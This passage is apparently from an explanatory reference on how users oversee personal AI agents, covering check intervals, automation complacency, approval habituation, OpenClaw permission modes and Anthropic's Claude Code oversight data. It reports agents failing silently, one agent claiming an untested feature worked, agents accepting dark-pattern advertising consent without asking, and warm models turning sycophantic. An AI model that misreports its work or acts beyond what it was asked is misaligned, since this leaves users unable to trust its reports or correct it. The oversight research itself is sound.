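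Nobody knows λ or h very precisely for their own agent, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. A mistake rate four times as high only halves the best interval. Murthy and Rambabu likewise found that errors in estimating costs made relatively little difference to their results.

They also found that different products need different schedules. In two iron foundries, they compared a standard plan of testing 30 castings every hour with a plan calculated from their model. The calculated plan was to test 28 castings every 80 minutes for plates used on telephone poles, and 32 every 23 minutes for cylinder liners. For the liners, the estimated cost fell from 119 rupees an hour to 79, though some of that saving came from also changing the threshold for raising an alarm. An agent that can spend money probably needs more frequent checks than one that only files newsletters, even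 if the same person owns both.

### Assumptions, and harms that checks can't reach

*An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) sets out the usual assumptions for a factory. Faults begin at random, at a constant average rate. Only an inspection reveals them, and they continue until someone corrects them. The formulas here also assume that checks are evenly spaced, that false alarms cause no loss, and that the user can stop a mistake as soon as they recognise it.

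Some of these assumptions won't hold for a personal agent. Mistakes may cluster after a software update or when the user gives the agent an unfamiliar job, so checks would be more valuable then. A bank's fraud alert might reveal a mistake before the user would have found it.

The most doubtful assumption is that every check has the same chance of catching a mistake, regardless of what earlier checks missed. Suppose half of all mistakes appear clearly in the agent's messages and the user always catches them, while the other half never appear there. The first check still catches 50% of mistakes, but later checks catch none. For checks every eight hours, the formula would give a mean delay of 12 hours, but half the mistakes would run until something outside the chat revealed them. Rereading the same summary doesn't reveal an omission, so it's better for some checks to use a different source,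 such as a card statement.

The formulas also apply only to harm that grows over time and that the user can halt. Repeated spending fits, as does a faulty mail filter that deletes a few wanted messages every day. An email sent to the wrong person doesn't fit, because most of the harm is done when the recipient reads it. With hourly instead of daily checks, the user would find out sooner and might be able to apologize sooner, but only a check before the email is sent can prevent the mistake.

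Some mistakes become permanent after a deadline. Suppose an airline refunds a mistaken booking in full for 24 hours. Three checks in that time, each with an independent 50% chance of catching the mistake, would catch 87.5% of mistakes (1 − 0.5³), while one check would catch half. The benefit depends on how many good chances the user gets before the deadline, so a single reminder two hours before it might be more useful than a regular schedule.

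### Checks in the middle of a task

An early mistake in a single task can spoil everything that follows. For example, an agent that picks the wrong flight may then book a hotel and a taxi for the wrong day. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to find the best points for an agent to stop and ask whether its work so far was right.

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents for jobs such as planning a trip and filling an online shopping cart. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let people take control of its screen while it worked, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to look. But one participant said that if every step needed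 checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places the checks to minimise the expected time for the whole task, including repairs. In a test with 48 people, it cut the average time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The participants were there to monitor an agent and fix its mistakes, so they answered each request promptly. A chat user might leave a request unread for three hours, and the agent would have to wait or carry on without an answer. The time saving therefore may not carry over to chat, but catching the wrong flight before the agent books the hotel should still help.

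### Phone alerts and batches

A phone alert can prompt a check-in long before the user would otherwise have opened the thread. Pielot, Church and de Oliveira (2014), in *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications*, logged the alerts that 15 people received over a week. Participants received about 64 a day on average, mostly from messaging apps and email, and typically viewed them within minutes, even when the phone was on silent.

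This is encouraging for oversight by chat, but viewing an alert is only the first step in a check. If the parking agent sends "Parking sorted!" every morning, the user could read it within a minute each time and still lose £350 in a fortnight. A prompt alert shortens T, but d depends on what the message contains and how carefully the user reads it. The study is also small and old, and an agent's alert is now one of dozens the user receives.

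Batching means holding alerts back and delivering them together. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, tested it on 237 people for two weeks. Those who received their alerts in three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and more in control of their phones. Those who received no alerts got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. The experiment measured how people felt and did not test whether batching would help them catch more of an agent's mistakes.

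Three evenly spaced daily batches would add an average of four hours to the delay before a user could see an alert. For the parking agent, that is about £4 of harm, which may be acceptable in exchange for fewer interruptions. The same delay could be too long for an airline seat that someone else might take. A service could batch routine reports and immediately send alerts about new charges or cancellations, although deciding which events justify an interruption is itself a problem.

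### What OpenClaw users noticed too late

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) is a large study of what OpenClaw users wrote on Reddit. The researchers collected 1.1 million posts and comments from late January to late April 2026 and used a language model to select and label first-person accounts, which left 73,093 posts. The labels covered the value at stake (such as dependability or affordability), the part of the agent involved, and whether the agent had lived up to that value. The researchers also analysed a sample of 240 excerpts in detail.

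Posts about what the agent delivered were mostly positive. The value at stake was met in 76% of posts where the main outcome was time saved or lost, but in only 29% where it was the work of supervising the agent. Among the parts of the agent, tracking its usage and charges had the lowest figure, at 35%.

Some of the failures gave no sign that anything was wrong. One user wrote that free models "don't always fail loudly" and could return an unfinished stub instead. Another said that when one model returned nothing, OpenClaw switched to a different one without showing an error. The agent told a third user that an untested feature worked. Ma and colleagues concluded that users stopped treating a finished run as evidence that the work was done, and went back to checking it themselves.

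Users often discovered costs in the same way. One didn't know what the agents were spending until the bill arrived. Another reported that an agent had used 2.88 million tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for) in half an hour of simple jobs, such as playing a song on YouTube. A user who had set an alert at 40,000 tokens still couldn't keep messages below 100,000.

Ma and colleagues therefore recommend a hard spending limit, since an alert comes only after the money is spent. With a limit of £50 a month, the parking agent could waste money on two tickets before its payments stopped, whether or not the user was checking. Software outside the model would have to enforce the limit, because a model that gets its task wrong might get its budget wrong too.

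Some users set a rule in advance for actions they couldn't reverse at a later check-in. One user's rule for outgoing messages was that "nothing sends without a human", and that decision was the user's only part in the run. Ma and colleagues found that people were comfortable with limits set before a run and records they could read afterwards. People complained when a request during the run repeated a question they had already answered or appeared on a screen they weren't looking at.

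These posts can't show how common silent failures are. They come from early adopters who chose to write about their experience, and one person may have written many of them. The human coders who checked a sample of the model's labels could see those labels first, which may have made them more likely to agree. Users also can't complain about failures they never noticed, so no study of posts could count those.

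### Runs that nobody asked for that day

Many agents also start work without a new message from the user, either at a set time or when something happens, such as an email arriving. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", which regularly wakes the agent to look for anything that needs doing. One user in the study by Ma and colleagues was paying for 48 heartbeats a day, one every half hour, just to check whether anything was scheduled. Another had OpenClaw build a script that pays for parking at times when the user used to get tickets.

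Even a small error rate adds up when an agent runs often. If one run in 5,000 starts a lasting mistake, an agent that runs every half hour, or 48 times a day, makes about 0.01 such mistakes a day, the rate in the example above. An error in a standing instruction can also repeat on every run. During the mean delay of 12 hours, the agent would run 24 times and might send the same client 24 unwanted reminders.

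The user is also less likely to notice when a scheduled run goes wrong. Someone who texts an agent to move a flight expects a reply and will probably notice if none comes. After a scheduled run, silence could mean that there was nothing to do or that the agent stopped working days ago. Reporting every run isn't a good solution. One OpenClaw user complained of getting a Telegram message each time, even when the script had found nothing new.

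A single daily report would avoid both problems, provided it arrived even on days when nothing happened, so that a missing report would be a warning. The program that schedules the runs could compile it from action records, listing the number of runs, the changes made and the money spent. The parking agent's report might read "1 run, 1 payment: £25, Station Road car park", which would be enough for a user who parks on the other side of town to notice the mistake.

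## Why users check less when an agent usually works

A user will spot the wrong car park in a daily report only if they read it, and after sixty mornings of correct payments many people would have stopped reading. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for this tendency to check an automated system less because it has usually worked. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits, where a person does some tasks by hand while a machine does another. Researchers have recently begun to study people who supervise AI agents.

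In the four-step formula, complacency lowers the chance that the user sees a sign of the mistake in time. It can also lower the chance that they recognise it, since people notice less when they glance than when they read carefully.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But automation removes the practice people need to take over. Monitoring also requires steady attention, and Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for much more than half an hour when very little happens on the display. The paper is a short argument about industrial plants and contains no experiment.

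In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants fly a simple simulator on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any faults the system missed. For some participants, the system always corrected the same share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

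People whose system's performance kept changing caught about 82% of the faults it missed, compared with about 33% for people whose system performed steadily. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly all the faults, whether the system was steady or not. Complacency therefore depended on having something else to do, as a user texting an agent from a school gate almost always does.

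In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions for a car trip with varying amounts of help from a computer program, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had noticed the facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. Similarly, a user who reads that the new flight leaves at 9:10 on Friday knows the time, but someone who had compared the fares themselves would also know which ones included a bag.

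Later reviews support both findings. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't overcome it. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed. This was most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Most personal agents go further and also carry out the choice, for example by buying the flight they selected.

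These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the machines in them failed far more often than people would tolerate in an agent that can spend their money. The experiments show that complacency exists and that competing tasks cause it, but we can't use them to estimate how much less a person checks an agent after it has worked well over text message for three months.

### Complacency, automation bias and the vigilance decrement

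Complacency is easy to confuse with automation bias and the vigilance decrement, which call for different remedies. Suppose the parking agent reports a payment at the wrong car park. A user who doesn't open the report because the last sixty were fine is being complacent. A user who reads it, wonders about the car park and assumes the agent has information about a road closure is showing automation bias, which means giving a machine's output too much weight against other evidence. A user who watches the agent's browser for an hour and misses a wrong click near the end is affected by the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in people's ability to spot something during a long watch.

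Shorter monitoring sessions help with the vigilance decrement, but they don't help a user who never opens the report. Sending the user a receipt helps with automation bias only if the user trusts the receipt over the agent.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that alerted them to events, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, people followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted it.

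AI agents can also influence decisions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts analyse a data set with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

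Following the agent wasn't a mistake, because both options were reasonable. The effect of the agent's lean on the final recommendation was also smaller, at 17 percentage points, and may be due to chance. But the trial suggests that a user's approval is weak evidence that the user decided independently. If an agent texts that the 9:10 is the best of Friday's flights, a user who replies "great, book it" may have contributed little to the choice.

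### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, much as baggage screeners look for weapons, and varied how often a tool was present. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
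|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The share of tools that people missed more than quadrupled, but the number they missed fell by more than 90% because there were far fewer to miss. If agents followed the same pattern, a user who half-watched a very reliable agent would miss fewer mistakes than one who closely watched a poor agent. But each mistake would be more likely to go unnoticed, which matters a great deal if one is an email to the wrong client or a payment of several thousand pounds.

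Checking less isn't always a failing, because the formula for the best interval between checks gives longer intervals when mistakes are rarer. In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would, given how reliable the system is. By that standard, someone who checks often enough can still miss a mistake through bad luck without being complacent.

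But users can't easily apply this standard to themselves, because they judge an agent by the mistakes they have noticed. The landlord's email disappeared without any sign in the chat, so the user counts that afternoon's work as another success. An agent whose mistakes stay hidden will seem more reliable than it is, and the user will check it less than they should.

### Hidden defects that looked fine

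The closest laboratory evidence on AI agents comes from programmers. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without looking closely. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some had decided that a job wasn't important enough to check, which may be sensible. Others didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

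The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the Python programming language. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an obvious defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a hidden defect that passed them. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Each person could read the code, test it with their own examples, question the agent or make corrections.

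One task was to add up the charges on a customer's account. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks. They then saw how their three programs had really done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. They did some extra checking in about the same share of these tasks in both rounds (92% in the first and 91% in the second), but in the second round their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement.

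Participants missed or failed to fix 43 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded, so confidence was almost no guide to whether the program worked. Time was a better guide, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

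Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where attempts failed. In 6 of the 71 tasks, people did only the required check. In 23, they did something general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40, they tested something the task required, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and two more were fixed in other ways. The largest group of failures therefore came from people who did extra checking but didn't test what the task required.

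The same thing could easily happen in a chat. The agent can answer a general question like "Did everything go OK?" by repeating its summary, but "Does the Friday ticket include a suitcase?" makes it look up the one fact that matters. A long exchange isn't proof of good oversight either. One interviewee said that even a long interaction could be mindless when the follow-ups were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

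Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds for personal agents, knowledge of the subject helps users catch errors more than familiarity with the agent does. A user might notice when the agent gets their landlord's name wrong but miss a mistake about airline baggage rules.

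The overall success rate shouldn't be read as typical, because success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The participants were there to hand in correct programs, and they had the code on a large screen. One said the tasks felt low-stakes, so people might take more care with real work. But someone who gets the agent's message while cooking dinner would probably spend less than 5.8 minutes on it.

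### How long caution lasts after a failure

A visible mistake seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from six people. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, though, participants fixed about four in ten hidden defects whether or not they had already met an obvious failure in that round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

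It does fit the cockpit experiment, in which people stayed alert when the automation's reliability kept falling and rising. It also suggests that a chat user is most exposed just after the agent seems to have recovered from a mistake. Suppose the agent books a Saturday flight by mistake, apologises and corrects it. The user will probably read the next confirmation closely. If that one is fine, the user may go back to glancing at confirmations, although a single success is weak evidence that the agent's underlying problem has gone away.

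### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Supervision also fails for reasons other than complacency. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who could watch an agent work in a browser and take over at any time. The web pages contained "dark patterns", designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to marketing or a fee that appears only at the end.

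The researchers first tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern. They recorded separately whether an agent's written reasoning mentioned the trick and whether the agent avoided it. Agents often failed to recognise the tricks, and even when they recognised them, they tended to put finishing the task first. One agent, running on GPT-4o, had to subscribe to a content creator. The page made consent to personalised advertising look compulsory, and the agent consented without asking the user.

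Tang and colleagues then compared the best-performing agent working alone, people working alone, and people supervising that agent. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the tricks, but not all of them. Supervisors focused on following the agent and missed things elsewhere on the page, and following it also took more mental effort. The controls also limited what they could do. People working alone fell for tricks too, mostly through habit and mental shortcuts, so a supervisor may well have the blind spot that the page's designer was counting on.

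The agents in this study date from 2025, and current ones may resist such pages better. The findings about people are probably less dated. The main lesson for chat users is that even a full view of the browser left gaps in oversight, and a chat thread shows none of the page. A user who reads "You're subscribed!" can't tell that the agent also agreed to advertising.

### How experienced users oversee coding agents

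For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents all day, most with at least seven years' experience. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would miss the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

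Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews can't establish how many mistakes these habits let through, but they do explain why the habits exist. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

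Two of the developers' methods are easy to use in chat. A user can set a spending limit in advance, and can give specific instructions, such as "Friday morning, with a suitcase, under £150" instead of "move my flight to Friday". Watching the agent and reviewing its work are harder on a phone, for the reasons given earlier.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on what experienced users do. It analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The increase could be a sign of complacency.

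But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting.

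### Complacency or a better method?

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since programmers probably learn something about when to step in from thousands of hours of practice. Approving every action is also a poor benchmark, because people may come to approve by habit. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. Some of these interruptions prevent harm, and many only save time. Anthropic's own model sorted them into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

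Beginners could stop a mistake by refusing the action at the approval prompt, while experienced users who had turned the prompts off could stop it only by interrupting. The interruption rate could therefore nearly double even as users caught a smaller share of mistakes. To find out whether experienced users catch a smaller share, researchers would have to plant known mistakes and compare how many each group catches. *Looks Fine to Me* used this method and found that frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones.

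The trend has other possible explanations. People who are still using a tool after 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, since anyone who found it unreliable probably stopped using it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder work, which would need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings. In recent versions, a second model reviews actions in place of the user by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

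The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same data less dramatically, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but only rose from one turn in 20 to one in 11.

The figures look more like a sensible change of method than neglect, at least for software. Programmers can run the code, compare it with the previous version and usually restore the old one. Anthropic warns that the pattern may differ where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. The personal tasks in this reference vary in how hard they are to check. Anyone can check a flight booking in half a minute by opening the airline's confirmation, but checking that an agent was right to delete 300 emails means looking through all of them.

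### Whether a chat user can interrupt well

To interrupt an agent well, a person has to be watching, see what it is doing and know enough to notice when it goes wrong. Claude Code's users are often well placed to do all three. Half of the agent's turns finish within about 45 seconds, and its work appears on the same screen as the user's project. The users are also well practised. In a later report covering use up to April 2026, Anthropic put their average use at 20 hours a week.

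A chat user typically has none of this while the agent works. The thread may show only that the agent is typing, or nothing at all. Someone who texts about a flight and puts the phone away might not look again until 40 minutes later, after the agent has already paid.

Chat therefore makes it easy to adopt only half of the experienced programmer's method. Granting a standing permission takes one tap, but stepping in when something looks wrong requires a view of the agent's work that the thread doesn't provide. A user who loosens the permissions after a good first month may feel like an expert who has learned when to trust the agent, but they now approve fewer actions and still can't see when to step in.

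Checking less could still be a good decision for some tasks. If the agent files newsletters, the user can fix a mistake whenever they find it, and watching would be a waste of time. For payments and outgoing email, the user would need another way to catch mistakes before they happen if they were to stop approving each action. Muse's browser view offers one, but users have to suspect that something is worth watching before they open it.

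### Friendly agents and trust

An agent in a chat app writes in the same place as the user's friends, and often in the same style. It may have a name, call itself "I", apologize and use the occasional emoji. Experiments with other machines suggest that these features can raise trust without making the machine more reliable.

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove themselves, some rode in a self-driving car, and some rode in the same car with a name, a gender and a human voice. People trusted the car more when it had these human features, as measured by their answers, behaviour and physical reactions. The car drove identically with and without them, so the extra trust had no basis in its performance. Because the car had either all three features or none, we can't tell whether a name alone would have had the same effect.

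People may also keep trusting a machine for longer after it starts to fail if it seems human. In *Almost Human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a supposed human, and the advice became less reliable over time. Trust fell less when the adviser seemed more human. This is worrying for oversight because users should quickly lose some trust in an agent that has started making mistakes.

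The evidence that written style alone increases trust is weaker. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) showed 2,165 people answers from a simulated AI model. People rated the information as more accurate when they heard a voice as well as read the text. Answers that used "I" instead of "the system" also seemed more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. So Instinct, which people can phone, might gain more unearned trust from its voice than a text-only agent would from a chatty style.

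Expressing doubt can also make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. A personal agent could similarly say, "I'm not sure whether you need a suitcase, so I booked without one." This works only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, and it had no doubts about the landlord's email.

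Friendliness may affect the accuracy of an agent's messages as well as how people read them. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to write more warmly. The warmer versions made more factual errors and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when a user sounded sad. They tested conversation, not reports on completed tasks, but an agent with the same tendency might play down a mistake such as forgetting a bag.

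None of these experiments counted how often people checked a personal agent's work. Someone can rate a machine as trustworthy and still check the receipt, and people might ask a pleasant agent more questions because they enjoy talking to it. A simple, direct test would give two groups the same agent with the same planted mistakes, chatty for one group and plain for the other, and count how many wrong bookings each group finds.

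## What happens when approval becomes a habit

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for an answer even when the user has stopped checking on it, but the user can answer without reading the prompt. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or warning they see repeatedly. A habituated user keeps approving requests, and the record of approvals looks the same as if they had thought about each one.

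With approval prompts, oversight depends mostly on recognition, the third step in the four-step formula, and habituation makes recognition less likely.

### From a blocked command to a reply in chat

Suppose the user at the school gate runs OpenClaw on a computer at home and texts it an instruction to free up disk space. The model responds with a request to run a command that empties the Downloads folder.

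By default, OpenClaw would run this command without asking, according to its *Exec approvals*. Users get prompts only if they choose a stricter setting. *Permission modes* lists five settings. "Deny" blocks every command, "allowlist" runs only commands on an approved list, and "full" runs everything. "Ask" runs the commands on the list and asks the user about the rest. "Auto" has an automated reviewer check commands that aren't on the list first, and brings only some of them to the user.

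If the user has chosen "ask" and the command isn't on the list, OpenClaw holds it and creates a request with its own ID. It can forward the request to a chat app, including Slack, Telegram and iMessage, according to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*. Some apps show buttons, and on WhatsApp and Signal the user can answer with an emoji reaction. Elsewhere, the user types "/approve", the ID and one of three answers:

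- "allow-once" runs this command and nothing else. If the agent changes the command after sending the request, OpenClaw won't run the new version.
- "allow-always" runs the command and saves a standing permission.
- "deny" blocks the command and tells the agent so.

OpenClaw also checks who is answering. Everyone in a group chat may be able to see the request, but only people the owner has authorised can approve it. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, OpenClaw normally treats the silence as a refusal.

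Add-on programs, called plugins, can ask for approval of other actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests*, these requests can have a title of up to 80 characters and a description of up to 512. They allow less time to answer, expiring after two minutes unless the programmer sets a different limit, which can be at most ten minutes. Someone who puts the phone away at the school gate would miss many of them. An expired request does no harm, but the task doesn't get done, and a user who comes home to several unfinished tasks has a reason to loosen the settings.

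### What one "always" covers

How much "always" permits depends on the kind of action, and the user may not know the rules when they tap the button.

| Action | What "always" covers in OpenClaw | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A command on the computer | The same command in the same folder | Until the user removes it |
| A tool on a connected service | That tool, with any content or settings | Until the user removes it |
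| A command in a scheduled job | The same command in that job | Until the user revokes it or changes the job, unless it has an expiry date |
| Another plugin request | Whatever the plugin's programmer chose, which may be only the current action | Depends on the plugin |

The rule for commands used to be looser. In an example from OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, a saved "always" for a text-search program covered every later use of that program. Since version 2026.8.1, each new permission applies only to the exact command and folder the user approved, and older permissions of this kind no longer work.

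Even an exact match can allow a new kind of harm. The command that empties the Downloads folder is identical each time, but the folder's contents change. When the user taps "always", the folder might hold only old installers. A month later it might also hold the only copy of a signed lease, and the agent would empty the folder without prompting the user.

The rule for connected services is broader. It applies when OpenClaw runs its agent through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The documentation's example is a tool that publishes pages. A user who taps "always" to publish a harmless page also allows the agent to publish any other page with that tool, including one that contains their home address.

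ChatGPT has a similar option, "Always allow", for apps that users connect to their personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, it lets supported actions go ahead without further prompts, but OpenAI doesn't offer it for actions that need additional safety review.

A single tap can replace many later decisions. Suppose an agent sends five emails a day and its user approves each one for two days, then taps "always". Over a year, the agent sends 1,825 emails and the user checks about ten of them, or roughly one in 180. The protection lost depends on how well the user would have checked the rest.

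### A planted command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on that question. Anthropic published it in August 2026, when it was about to make an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for most of its subscribers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

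The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automated reviewer, a separate model that checks each proposed action, blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were blocked by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
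| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked only 5% of the commands that the reviewer wrongly allowed (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). Requiring both to approve every command would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they received only a few doubtful requests, which is the idea behind having the agent interrupt selectively.

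The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late groups were different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group, or whether the command's timing was random.

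Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or cared little about a test environment that held none of their own files.

### How far the result carries over to chat

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was making the case for its automated reviewer, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the reviewer blocked in this experiment, which matters because a useless reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

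The artificial setting could bias the human result in either direction. People probably take more care when their own files are at risk, but they may also take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. With over a thousand testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the setting is a much larger source of doubt than the sample size.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may also have been doing different work.

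Chat users usually face different questions from those in the experiment. "Delete 300 emails?" is easier to understand than a line of code, and the owner of the inbox knows which emails matter. But a programmer at a desk can look at the project before answering, while a chat user may be crossing a road. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what share of harmful requests people would refuse in chat. It still shows that a prompt containing an obviously dangerous action can get past most of the people checking it.

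### Approving 97% of prompts but rejecting 39% of plans

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This figure alone is weak evidence that they approve out of habit, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one in 100 proposed commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who barely looked might approve the same share.

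Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that people will push back when a request describes the job in terms they care about. It doesn't show how often they catch harm, since a user may reject a safe plan simply because they want something different. In a chat, "I'll delete everything more than a year old, including emails from your landlord. OK?" is closer to a plan than 300 separate requests to delete an email.

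Many users also remove prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python to run anything, which has almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

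Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the task's importance, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A chat service could easily make this mistake by offering to stop asking after ten approvals in a row, since the user may have approved all ten without reading them.

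### Code reviewers over seven months

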